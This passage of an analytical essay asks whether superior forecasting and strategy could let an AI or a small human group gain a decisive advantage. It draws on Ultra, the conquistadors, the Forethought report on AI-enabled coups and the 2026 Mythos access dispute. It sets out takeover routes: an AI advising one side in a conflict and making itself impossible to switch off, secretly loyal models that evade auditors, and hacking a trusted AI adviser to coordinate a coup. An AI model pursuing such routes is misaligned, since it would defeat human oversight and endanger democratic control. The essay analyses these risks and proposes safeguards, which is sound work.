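Germany controlled the air, and the defenders were short of radios and heavy weapons. On the first night, a battalion commander who had lost contact with some of his companies withdrew from the hill above Maleme airfield. German transport planes began landing troops at the airfield the next day. Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence, had also kept troops on the coast to meet an attack from the sea. Historians disagree about whether he misread the intelligence.

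The warning still did the Germans a lot of harm. Their paratroopers suffered such heavy losses that Hitler never ordered another large airborne invasion, and Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, argues that the warning made their success a Pyrrhic victory. Harry Hinsley had worked at Bletchley Park and later became the official historian of British wartime intelligence. In a later talk with the same title (Hinsley, 1993), he recalled that the codebreakers felt commanders had misused their work on Crete, but he had come to think the codebreakers were possibly wrong.

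### How much Ultra shortened the war

Ultra was the British name for intelligence from breaking the enemy's most important codes. In the Mediterranean, the British often learned from it when supply ships would sail to General Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa. To hide their source, they had an aircraft or submarine "discover" each ship before they attacked it. According to Hinsley, the Germans and Italians concluded that Britain had 400 submarines there, when it had 25. In October 1942 the British sank 45% of the cargo that sailed. But similar information had been almost worthless at the end of 1941, because German air attacks had put the British base on Malta out of action and the British could do little with what they learned.

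In the Atlantic, Ultra protected convoys for a time with hardly any force behind it. Once Bletchley Park could read the German navy's messages in June 1941, the British steered convoys around the waiting submarines. Sinkings had averaged 282,000 tons a month in the four months to June. They fell to an average of 120,000 tons a month in the second half of the year, even though Germany had more submarines at sea. By March 1943 there were too many submarines to avoid, and the Allies had to fight them, using Ultra along with more escorts, long-range aircraft and better radar.

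Foreknowledge can therefore replace force when the aim is to avoid a fight. It might help an AI trying to escape detection more than one trying to take and hold territory.

Hinsley estimated that Ultra shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and probably by four. He thought that without it, Rommel would have taken Egypt in 1942, and the Allies would have taken at least a year longer to reopen the Mediterranean. German submarines would also have delayed the build-up for the Normandy landings. He thought the Allies couldn't have landed until 1946 at the earliest, and would have faced much stronger defences.

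Each step of this argument depends on the one before, so the total is very uncertain. Hinsley himself seems to have given different figures. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* reports his view that the war would certainly have lasted one year longer without Ultra, and perhaps two.

The atomic bomb is a bigger problem for the estimate. The United States had one ready by August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. Hinsley thought the Allies might well have used it on Germany if Germany had still been fighting, which could have ended the war long before 1947. His estimate also leaves open what the Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army, would have achieved in the meantime.

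John Ferris wrote the official history of GCHQ, the British agency that grew out of Bletchley Park. He thinks Bletchley's codebreakers hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates suggest. "Intelligence never wins a war on its own," he says in the BBC's *Bletchley Park’s contribution to WW2 'over-rated'*.

Hinsley agreed that the Allies would have won without Ultra, because the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain together were so much stronger than Germany. Some historians say the same about Midway, since American industry could build far more ships than Japan's. Cox objects that a defeat there might have forced President Roosevelt to give up his policy of defeating Germany first, with unpredictable results. But Cox's case for Midway's importance is mostly about how the war would have gone, and he doesn't argue that Japan would have won.

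### Keegan's case against intelligence

The military historian John Keegan argued more generally in *Intelligence in War* (2003) that good intelligence is usually necessary for victory but never enough, because force decides battles. He used Midway, Crete and earlier campaigns as examples. "War is ultimately about doing, not thinking," he wrote, as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *007 is cool, but overrated*. He credited the German victory on Crete to the soldiers' "almost mindless courage", according to a review by the historian Raymond Carr.

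Few specialists dispute the mild version of this view. Warner's *Intelligence in War*, a review for the CIA's journal, says that no working historian of intelligence thinks it is the key to victory. A review from the Hoover Institution argues that Keegan's own examples show that intelligence matters more than he admits. In the American Civil War, the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson eluded a much larger Union army in the Shenandoah Valley while he knew the ground better than his enemies did. The Hoover review also objects that any single cause will look minor if a historian lists enough causes for a battle's outcome.

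Much of the disagreement disappears if foreknowledge multiplies force. Suppose an army has 100 units but doesn't know where the enemy will attack, so only half of them reach the battle. An enemy with 60 units and perfect foreknowledge can send them all to the right place and outnumber the army there by 60 to 50. With only 40 units, the enemy would still be outnumbered. Better information can therefore decide a contest between fairly equal sides, but it doesn't help a very weak side much. In the 1982 Falklands War, GCHQ could tell British commanders within hours what orders Argentine forces had received, and Ferris doubts that Britain could have retaken the islands without this.

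Warner also points out that Keegan's book leaves out strategic intelligence, which helps national leaders set policy in peace as well as in war. This omission matters for the argument about AI because a superhuman forecaster might gain less from winning battles than from knowing which conflicts to avoid and when a rival would give way.

### Stolen secrets and good guesses

Ultra is a poor precedent for the AI forecasters that Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute test, because the British were reading their enemies' messages, while those systems mostly reason from public information. An AI system that hacked into a defence ministry would have a similar advantage, but it would need skill at hacking as well as forecasting.

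Stolen information can be very precise, but the victim can cut it off without knowing about the theft. When German submarines in the Atlantic began using a more complicated cipher machine in February 1942, Bletchley Park couldn't read their messages again until December. A change of code can't stop an opponent from making good inferences, but it is harder to know when to trust an inference than a stolen message.

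Nimitz had both kinds of foreknowledge. The decoded messages didn't tell him exactly where the Japanese carriers would be, so he made his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, give a specific estimate. Layton drew on other intelligence, the likely weather and what he had learned of Japanese thinking during his years in Japan. He predicted that the Americans would first sight the carriers at 6 a.m. on 4 June, 175 nautical miles from Midway on a bearing of 325 degrees. Nimitz later said that Layton was off by five miles, five degrees and five minutes, although Cox thinks the error was slightly larger. Layton couldn't have made this prediction without the codebreakers, who had identified Midway as the target. Their evidence still left room for doubt. Intelligence officials in Washington had discounted an attack on Midway, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Commander Joseph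 J. Rochefort*, so Nimitz had to decide whom to believe.

The Japanese made good inferences too, but didn't act on them. In a war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans did almost exactly what Nimitz later did. The umpire ruled the move impossible and gave the Japanese side its lost ships back.

Yamamoto had made an even better forecast in October 1940. *A Priceless Advantage* (Parker, 1993) quotes him telling Japan's prime minister that in a war with the United States he would "run wild" for six months or a year but had "utterly no confidence" in the second and third years. Midway came six months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. He urged the prime minister to avoid the war, but Japan fought it anyway, and Yamamoto planned the opening attack. His forecast met the first condition for a decisive strategic advantage, accuracy, but not the second, because his government didn't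 base its plans on it.

### The conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three campaigns in which small Spanish or Portuguese forces took control of large regions within a few years or decades. In Kokotajlo's account, these campaigns came close to 500 men conquering an empire of millions, which could never happen if foreknowledge and planning only multiplied the force a leader started with.

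| | Hernán Cortés in Mexico, 1519–21 | Francisco Pizarro in Peru, from 1532 | Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean, 1506–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European soldiers | About 500, later 1,000 | 168 at first | Usually about 1,000 |
| Local support | 80,000–200,000 warriors in the final assault | Some Inca generals and a series of puppet rulers | Allies in local conflicts |
| Information at the start | Rumours of a rich empire | The example of Cortés | A century of Portuguese voyages and fort-building around Africa |
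| Plan | Take the emperor hostage, then raise a revolt | Take the emperor hostage, then rule through puppets | Seize the ports that controlled trade |
| Technology | Steel armour, horses and guns, all new to the enemy | The same | Better ships, but some enemies had more cannon |
| Luck | Smallpox broke out during the war | An epidemic and a civil war had weakened the empire | No epidemic or civil war to help him |

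Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with only slightly better technology and strategy, even if it knows little about its opponents and its members fight among themselves. This challenges estimates like Paul Christiano's, in which a small team would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. Cortés didn't need to outproduce the Aztecs, because he got most of his army from their enemies. Kokotajlo imagines an AI doing something similar by advising one side in a human conflict and ending up in charge of the winners.

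Kokotajlo thinks technology alone can't explain these victories. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. In his view, the difference was that the Spanish and Portuguese had practice at conquest. They knew when to break a promise and how to turn a ruler's subjects against him, and their opponents had never met anyone like them. He adds that if the conquistadors had no such advantage in cunning, the lesson about small forces is even stronger. That may be true of takeovers in general, but the campaigns would then not be evidence of the value of strategic skill.

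### Disease, allies and failed expeditions

Several readers objected that disease accounted for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo added a caveat that his conclusion might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion hadn't changed.

The order of events in Mexico supports both sides. Cortés took the emperor Moctezuma hostage in November 1519, before smallpox arrived, and ruled through him for months, so disease can't explain his first success. But in the summer of 1520 the people of the capital, Tenochtitlan, drove the Spaniards out and killed many of them. Smallpox then spread through the region and killed Moctezuma's successor, and Cortés took the city the following year. In Peru, many historians think that a European disease killed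 the emperor before Pizarro arrived and so set off the civil war between two of his sons.

Allies mattered at least as much. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army. Many of the others came from Tlaxcala, a state that the Aztecs had fought for decades without conquering. The Tlaxcalans were partly fighting their own war, and the Spaniards were useful newcomers. The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), gives most weight to disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. He also warns that much of the evidence for the conquistadors' brilliance comes from their own accounts. They wrote to the king to ask for rewards, so they had reason to exaggerate their own part and play down their allies'.

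Studying famous winners also makes conquest look easier than it was. If 100 small expeditions each had a 3% chance of conquering an empire, about three would succeed even if all the leaders were equally skilled. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests from one corner of Europe in one period can't be a coincidence, and that the Spanish took the two largest empires in the Americas. He is probably right that the Spanish and Portuguese had some shared advantage. But they shared ships and steel as well as experience, and in the Americas they had more resistance to the diseases they brought.

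The conquistadors had quite a few failures, although Kokotajlo says there weren't many to set against their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the Spanish force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four are known to have survived. Hernando de Soto had served with Pizarro in Peru. From 1539 he led more than 600 men through what is now the southern United States for three years, then died there without conquering anything. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept much of their land for another three centuries. Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea to its competitors. In 1521, a Chinese fleet drove the Portuguese away from the coast near Hong Kong.

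De Soto failed even though he had the same technology as Pizarro and had watched his methods at first hand. He also captured local chiefs, but none of them ruled an empire that he could take over. The Mapuche had no single ruler whose capture would have made the rest obey. The Aztec and Inca empires had capitals and emperors that a small group could seize, and many resentful subjects it could recruit. Cunning therefore seems to have mattered most where the conquistadors could exploit a society's own divisions and institutions.

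An AI with excellent strategic skill might find plenty of opportunities in the modern world, which has many rivalries and some very centralised governments. It would still have to offer its allies something they wanted and avoid being discarded once they had won. The Tlaxcalans could probably have destroyed Cortés's battered force when it retreated to their territory in 1520, but they kept him as an ally. By the time Spain began to break its promises to them, ships had brought many more Spaniards and epidemics had killed much of the native population. An AI would also need reinforcements, such as more copies of itself and computers that its allies couldn't switch off.

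## Strategic advice in AI-enabled coups

The conquistadors did best where they could take over a state whose people already obeyed an emperor. Coups are similar, because plotters don't need to raise an army if the existing one will follow them. A coup is therefore a way to meet the fourth condition for a decisive strategic advantage, gains in money or force, with few resources. If a coup happened in the country that led the world in AI, the plotters might then dominate other countries.

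*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state illegitimately. It focuses mainly on the risk from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies, rather than from AI systems with aims of their own. Strategic planning is one of several AI abilities that could help such a group, along with weapons design, persuasion and hacking.

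### Three sources of risk

The argument assumes AI far more capable than anything available in 2025, able to outperform top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and to control robots that replace soldiers. By 2030, if such systems ran as efficiently as the human brain, an AI company could perhaps run millions or billions of copies, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. The risk exists whether there is one leading AI project or several, though it is greater with one, and whether or not the country is a democracy. Plotters could also succeed with AI that only seemed loyal, then lose power to it later.

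Forethought thinks such AI would make coups easier in three ways:

- AI workers could be loyal to one leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and AI systems that replaced them might not refuse.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties. A system might appear to serve the army while working for the head of the company that built it, and it could pass on this loyalty to the systems it helped to design.
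- A few people could have exclusive access to AI capabilities that nobody else has, including strategic planning.

### Where planning matters

The report describes two kinds of coup. In the first, the plotters control military AI and need few or no human soldiers. The second includes conventional coups and "backsliding", in which a head of state gradually removes the checks on their own power. Backsliding can end in an "executive coup", when no effective checks remain. Strategic planning matters much more in some of these routes than in others.

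| Route | What it mainly depends on | What strategic planning adds |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that obeys one leader | Robots that replace soldiers | Political ways to get the robots approved |
| Military AI with a secret loyalty | Training that auditors can't detect | Little |
| Hacking military AI | Hacking skill far above the defenders' | Little |
| Secretly building new weapons | Automated research and factories | Ways to avoid attention |
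| Conventional military coup | Soldiers who go along with it | Judging and influencing what officers expect |
| Backsliding and executive coup | Powers the leader already holds | Winning elections, choosing allies, weakening checks |

Planning contributes most to backsliding. In AXRP's August 2025 interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. The change took years of manoeuvring between the government and its opponents. A slow contest like this gives a good strategist many chances to make small gains and correct mistakes, without having to predict far ahead.

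Even so, the report's fictional executive coup doesn't rely on strategy alone. The head of state has AI systems with superhuman skill in political strategy, persuasion and law, but also uses them for mass surveillance and for a cyberattack to justify emergency powers. In the fictional military coup, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it so that it tells everyone the coup has already won. This plan requires excellent hacking but only ordinary strategic skill, because it works by exploiting other people's trust in the adviser's strategic judgement.

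Davidson told AXRP that a head of state with a loyal robot army would not need a "super genius strategy AI", because the plan would be obvious. He thought it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access to AI would be enough without loyal AI in the army and government. The most obvious use of such access would be to ask how to get loyal systems into those institutions, so on this view strategic advice is mainly a way to obtain force.

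He also expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding or mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Forethought adds in a footnote that extra workers seem to help less in politics and strategy than in technology, which makes it harder to say what superhuman skill would achieve. A million AI campaign managers would all be working on the same election, so they couldn't each test a separate plan the way a million AI engineers could each test a design.

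### Why soldiers join a coup

Forethought's account of conventional coups draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh used 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, and 300 hours of interviews with participants, to explain why some succeed. Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what everyone else is doing, whereas other theories treat it as a battle won by the stronger side or an election among officers won by the more popular side. Soldiers usually find it hard to tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* points out. They also want to avoid a civil war. So they join the side they expect to win.

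A made-up example shows how this can overcome their personal preferences. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 10 and being on the losing side at 0, and values supporting the government at an extra 4 because he believes in it. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of succeeding, joining it is worth 10p to him and resisting is worth 10(1 − p) + 4. He joins if

10p > 10(1 − p) + 4, or p > 0.7.

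An army of such officers would defend the government if they all expected one another to, but would overthrow it if they all became more than 70% sure that the coup would succeed. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of an army could sometimes be enough for a coup, as long as the rest didn't know how many of their colleagues opposed it.

Governments can use the same logic. In 1981 King Juan Carlos of Spain appeared on television in military uniform to oppose a coup, and Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that this broadcast defeated it. In the Soviet Union in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters. But Yeltsin's side convinced people that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers, and the plotters called off their attack on the parliament because they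 doubted their troops would obey.

In *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, the historian Danny Orbach (2017) considers Singh's theory useful but thinks it underrates ideology and civilians. Seven of the eight coups Singh studied in detail happened in Ghana, and the dataset excludes coups before 1950. In Germany in July 1944, both sides assumed soldiers would not turn against Hitler while he was alive, so the plot collapsed once they learned he had survived. In Japan in 1936, some undecided officers were leaning towards the rebels until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. In Turkey in 2016, rebels took over a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks.

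The example above can include ideology. If supporting the government were worth more than 10 to an officer, he would resist even a coup that was certain to succeed. Singh's theory works best where few people have such strong convictions. In mature democracies, many soldiers' commitment to the constitution is a serious obstacle to a military coup, whatever advice the plotters receive.

### What better predictions of loyalty would change

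Plotters risk exposure whenever they ask someone to join them. If they approach 20 people and each has a 5% chance of reporting them, the chance that nobody reports them is only 36%. If better predictions let them choose people with a 1% chance of reporting them, the chance that nobody does rises to 82%.

But the government can make predictions too, and it has more information about its own officers. Gunitsky (2026) says in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that an AI system could detect changes in an official's spending or meetings without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. Such a system would still flag many loyal officers, because they far outnumber plotters. Suppose 10 officers out of 1,000 are plotting, and the system classifies 95% of both plotters and loyal officers correctly. It will flag about 59 people, of whom only nine or ten are plotters.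 The government could stop the plot by investigating all 59, but if it dismissed them all, it might turn loyal officers into enemies.

Better prediction would therefore probably make military coups harder and executive coups easier, since the incumbent has most of the data in both cases.

Knowing people's loyalties isn't enough to predict a coup's outcome. In the example, a perfect reading of the officer's loyalty would reveal the 4 but not p, which depends on what he thinks other officers will do and can change within minutes. Civilian opinion can be an even poorer guide. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* revisits an earlier argument that a coup in Lesotho was unlikely because surveys showed that most citizens rejected military rule. It concedes that people's earlier opinions about military rule don't predict whether they will support a particular coup.

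A trusted forecast could also affect whether a coup succeeds. If every officer in the example consulted the same AI forecaster during a crisis and it gave the coup a 90% chance of success, they would all join, and the forecast would come true. If it gave a 10% chance, they would all resist. So if an army relies on one AI adviser, whoever controls it can coordinate everyone else, even if its forecasts are no better than a human's.

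### Was Claude Mythos a case of exclusive access?

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI later judged that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting such flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. For a while, one company decided who could use an unusually powerful tool and prepare for its effects.

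On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. It also limited developers' use of Fable to build competing language models, and soon apologised for not making some of these limits visible. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Amazon told the White House on 12 June about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House then imposed export controls covering all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both models because the rule was so hard to comply with. Both were available again by November, although organisations still had to apply to use Mythos.

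*Open platforms beat power plays*, a letter published during the dispute, argues that Anthropic and the US government had both shown they could cut people off from the best models. It reports that many companies and countries responded by looking for AI that nobody else could switch off. The Stimson Center thinks that governments could use access limits as political leverage over AI companies, and that the public should therefore examine how the limits affect democracy as well as whether they are technically justified.

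Commenters on *The policy surrounding Mythos marks an irreversible power* disagreed about whether companies would keep much stronger models secret. One thought the US government would insist on privileged access and some control. Another pointed to signs that OpenAI would release a model as capable as Mythos if it had one. Government access would prevent a company from having such a model to itself, but access might still be limited to a few officials and executives.

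Mythos is only a partial example of what Forethought fears. Anthropic's staff and many outside organisations could use it, and the stated concern was hacking. There is no evidence that it gave anyone better political advice than public models did. Forethought recommends handling hacking abilities much as Anthropic did, by giving defenders of critical systems access first. But it recommends sharing strategic abilities widely, and a general-purpose model can have both. A company that holds back a model because it can hack also holds back its strategic advice, so a sensible precaution against hacking could increase the risk of a coup.

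### Objections to the role of strategic advice

Strategic advice doesn't give coup plotters the manpower they need. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing military power is much harder than many writers suggest. He is discussing rogue AI, but human plotters with only a good plan would have the same difficulty. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of threats to civilian control, notes that AI systems can contribute to a coup but can't cause one just by coordinating with each other.

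Forethought replies that military robots could supply the manpower, and that plotters may not need much of it. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing. This answers the objection for a future army of robots, but it also implies that the robots would be decisive rather than the advice. Until armies have such robots, the objection still applies strongly to plotters who don't already command soldiers.

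Heads of state may benefit most from strategic advice because they command soldiers. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, which is lower mainly because the company's government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. Davidson's rough estimate for an AI-enabled coup in the United States was 10%, which he called "very made up". These numbers are guesses, but the difference in starting positions gives good reason to rank the risk from governments above the risk from companies.

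Rulers also need people's cooperation after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular, and got so little cooperation, that it handed back power. He thinks AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate. But Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that even human-level AI doesn't promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy". If they are right, a ruler who won by making resistance look hopeless could still fail once people saw that the government couldn't function without them.

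A leader might also ignore good advice, as Japan's government ignored Yamamoto's. Gunitsky notes that dictators usually choose loyal subordinates over talented ones, because the most capable general is also the one best placed to overthrow them. They might trust an AI adviser more if it seemed to have no ambitions of its own. But *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* warns that AI can make a ruler dependent on the companies that provide it, so a ruler might have good reason to distrust the AI adviser too. Forethought raises the more worrying possibility that a leader who had never considered a coup might start to after learning from an AI model that a coup would serve their aims.

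Several competing AI projects could keep one another in check. Davidson suggests that with two independent companies, each company's AI could examine the other's for secret loyalties, and one could have the power to shut down robots that the other controlled. A leader's opponents could also ask a rival company's model for advice. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that dividing power helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. Two companies offer little protection from a government that can give orders to both, or from an army whose officers all choose the same AI adviser because it is slightly better.

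AI models may refuse to help with an executive coup, but many of the steps towards one look like ordinary politics, such as lobbying, campaigning and drafting laws. A request for help with a single step gives a model little reason to refuse, and the pattern may become visible only over many conversations. Refusal is therefore a better defence against clearly illegal orders than against requests for political advice. Insiders at AI companies can also use versions with few safeguards, and senior officials might demand the same access.

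### Safeguards

Forethought's proposed rules first require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist coups. Systems in government should serve their institution's official purposes rather than a party or politician, and systems in companies should not help executives escape oversight by their boards. An AI adviser can do harm by misleading people, so it should also be truthful to everyone it deals with, and those people should be able to read the rules it follows.

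Such rules are hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when authorities may disagree about what the law requires. An AI that always deferred to the highest court could help its judges seize power. Davidson suggests that AI systems could instead predict what the judges would decide if they were acting in good faith, but somebody would still have to define good faith. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, worried that perfect obedience to the law could also prevent justified breaks with it, such as American independence. Davidson agreed that this was a real problem.

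An AI adviser secretly loyal to a leader could give the leader's opponents subtly bad advice, so Forethought wants independent auditors to see a model's training data and internal workings as well as its answers. It cites an experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in which teams that could see the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Forethought also wants companies to keep records of how people use their models, so that reviewers can spot suspicious patterns across requests that look innocent individually.

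Outside oversight of AI companies remained weak in late 2026. On 29 September, leaders of the largest companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. It therefore offers little protection against a coup by a company's leaders and no protection against a coup by the president.

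Contracts may not restrain a government much either. Forethought hopes that companies' terms of service will limit what officials can do with AI, since a government can't change those terms by itself. But the export controls of June 2026 showed how quickly a government can pressure a company by other means. Agreed limits would be harder to remove if legislators, courts and several companies all had a stake in them.

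Shared access is the most important safeguard for strategic skill in particular. Forethought recommends making these abilities public wherever possible, because it sees little catastrophic risk in this, except perhaps if AI became extremely persuasive. Where that isn't safe, the head of state and company executives should have no better access than a wide group of others, including company employees, auditors, legislators from several parties and trusted foreign governments. These people could use the same models to forecast the risk of a coup and work out how to reduce it.

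Access to the same model doesn't guarantee equally good advice, because the best results may require a lot of computing power. A president or chief executive might have thousands of times more of it than a parliamentary committee. Forethought therefore wants rules against misuse even where everyone can use the same model.

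## How long a lead in forecasting could last between firms and states

The fifth condition for a decisive strategic advantage is a lead that lasts long enough for its gains to accumulate. The leads that researchers can now measure between AI systems last for months.

### Leads measured in months

Metaculus estimated from its autumn 2025 bot tournament that general models were nine months behind specialised forecasting systems. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the five best bots with scaffolds scored 5 to 11 points more per question than the same models without them. The underlying models were gaining about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold was equivalent to roughly six to twelve months of model improvement. By July 2026, several people in the field had told Astral Codex Ten that nine months was an underestimate. In November 2026, Alexander put the gap at about six months and expected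 general models to match the best humans by the end of the year.

Nine months of progress is about 8 points on Metaculus's scale. If the leading system gave an 80% chance to an event that happened, a system nine months behind would typically have given it about 74%. An advantage of that size is useful over a long series of decisions, but it would rarely determine the outcome of a single one.

No company has this advantage to itself. In July 2026, a preliminary ranking by the Forecasting Research Institute placed 17 entries above superforecasters on ForecastBench's dataset questions. Inexperience isn't much of a barrier either, since Metaculus's survey of bot makers found almost no correlation between the time people had spent on a bot and its score.

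A rival that can't buy the best models, or doesn't trust the companies that sell them, can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the release dates of major open-weight models with the dates when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Several of the most important were between two and six months behind when they came out. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

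Other measures give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can train models on public test questions, even by accident.

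These are lags in general ability, and a scaffold can make up for much of the difference. A rival that put a good scaffold around the best open-weight model might forecast as well as someone who used the best closed model without one. Extra training can also help. The forecasting company Mantic trained an open-weight OpenAI model on questions that already had answers, and the trained model matched Gemini 3 Pro, one of the best closed models at the time, on past questions.

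### What could make a lead longer

Raschka counts from a closed model's public release, but the laboratory that built it may have been using it for some time before then. If a laboratory used a model privately for six months and an open-weight model caught up three months after the public release, the laboratory's staff would have had a nine-month lead. Delays before public release do happen, as when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations for about two months in 2026.

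Private data could widen a lead further. Anyone can train a forecasting system on past public questions and their answers, but a company whose customers tell it how their plans turned out has data that nobody else can use. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from users. However, feedback on a five-year plan takes five years to arrive, and faster computers can't shorten that wait.

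More computing power may also help. In Metaculus's survey, the 15 most successful bot makers spent about $1.40 per question, while the less successful half of the prize winners spent about $0.50. Both sums are trivial for a government. We can't tell from the survey whether accuracy would keep improving at a thousand times that cost, but if it did, rich states could buy forecasts that poor ones couldn't afford.

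The largest jump might come from AI that speeds up AI research. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. It argues that the first country to start one could turn a lead of a few months into a lead that its rivals couldn't close. According to the paper, most projections suggest that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

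Recursive improvement would probably help forecasting less than weapons research, because some forecasting error is irreducible. Suppose the avoidable part of every forecaster's Brier score halves each year and the leader is always six months ahead. If the leader's avoidable error is 0.040 today, its rival's is 0.057. Three years later, the figures are 0.005 and 0.007. The leader is still six months ahead, but its advantage in accuracy has shrunk from 0.017 to 0.002. This assumes both sides have the same information. A leader with better private data would have less irreducible error and could keep a real advantage.

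### Could gradual progress still produce a winner?

Many people who doubt that one project could take over the world expect AI progress to be gradual and widely shared. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted for the sake of argument Paul Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. His argument has five steps:

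1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, Germany in 1939 would probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 together.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years is worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.
3. A project can build up such a lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's published ones. It doesn't need to discover more than the rest of the world combined.
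4. Spying and leaks won't speed up as much as research, because they still depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but took four more years to build its own bomb.
5. The project can live on money from investors, a parent company or a government for several years, so it won't have to sell its secrets.

The first step is a guess about battles that never happened, and Kokotajlo points out that he is not a historian. But the mistake he later identified in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* was in the third step, where he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

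If a project has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the project is three years ahead. If AI then lets the rival gain 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Now suppose that 90% of the leading car's acceleration comes from a strong wind, representing public research, that pushes both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

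Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a period of rapid progress would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the 20th century. One commenter asked whether the power to conquer might depend on the lead in ideas, in which case the shrinking lead in time wouldn't matter. Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. But even then, a project would need some way to enlarge its lead, because it would start with an ordinary one, of a size that has never let anyone conquer the world.

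Kokotajlo thought that a single company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a transition lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. But a project that sells its discoveries can use the money to make more, and may overtake one that keeps its discoveries secret.

Christiano accepted that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company might take over the US government through lobbying, activism and some dirty tricks rather than war, since small groups often gain control of large ones.

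Companies that specialise in forecasting are likely to lose a lead quickly. They mostly build on general models that a few laboratories sell to everyone, so each new model improves their competitors' forecasts as well as their own. They also reveal some of what they know whenever they trade on it. A laboratory or a government is more likely to hold a long lead, because the laboratories have more to keep secret and a government could demand access to their unreleased models.

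### What states could learn about each other

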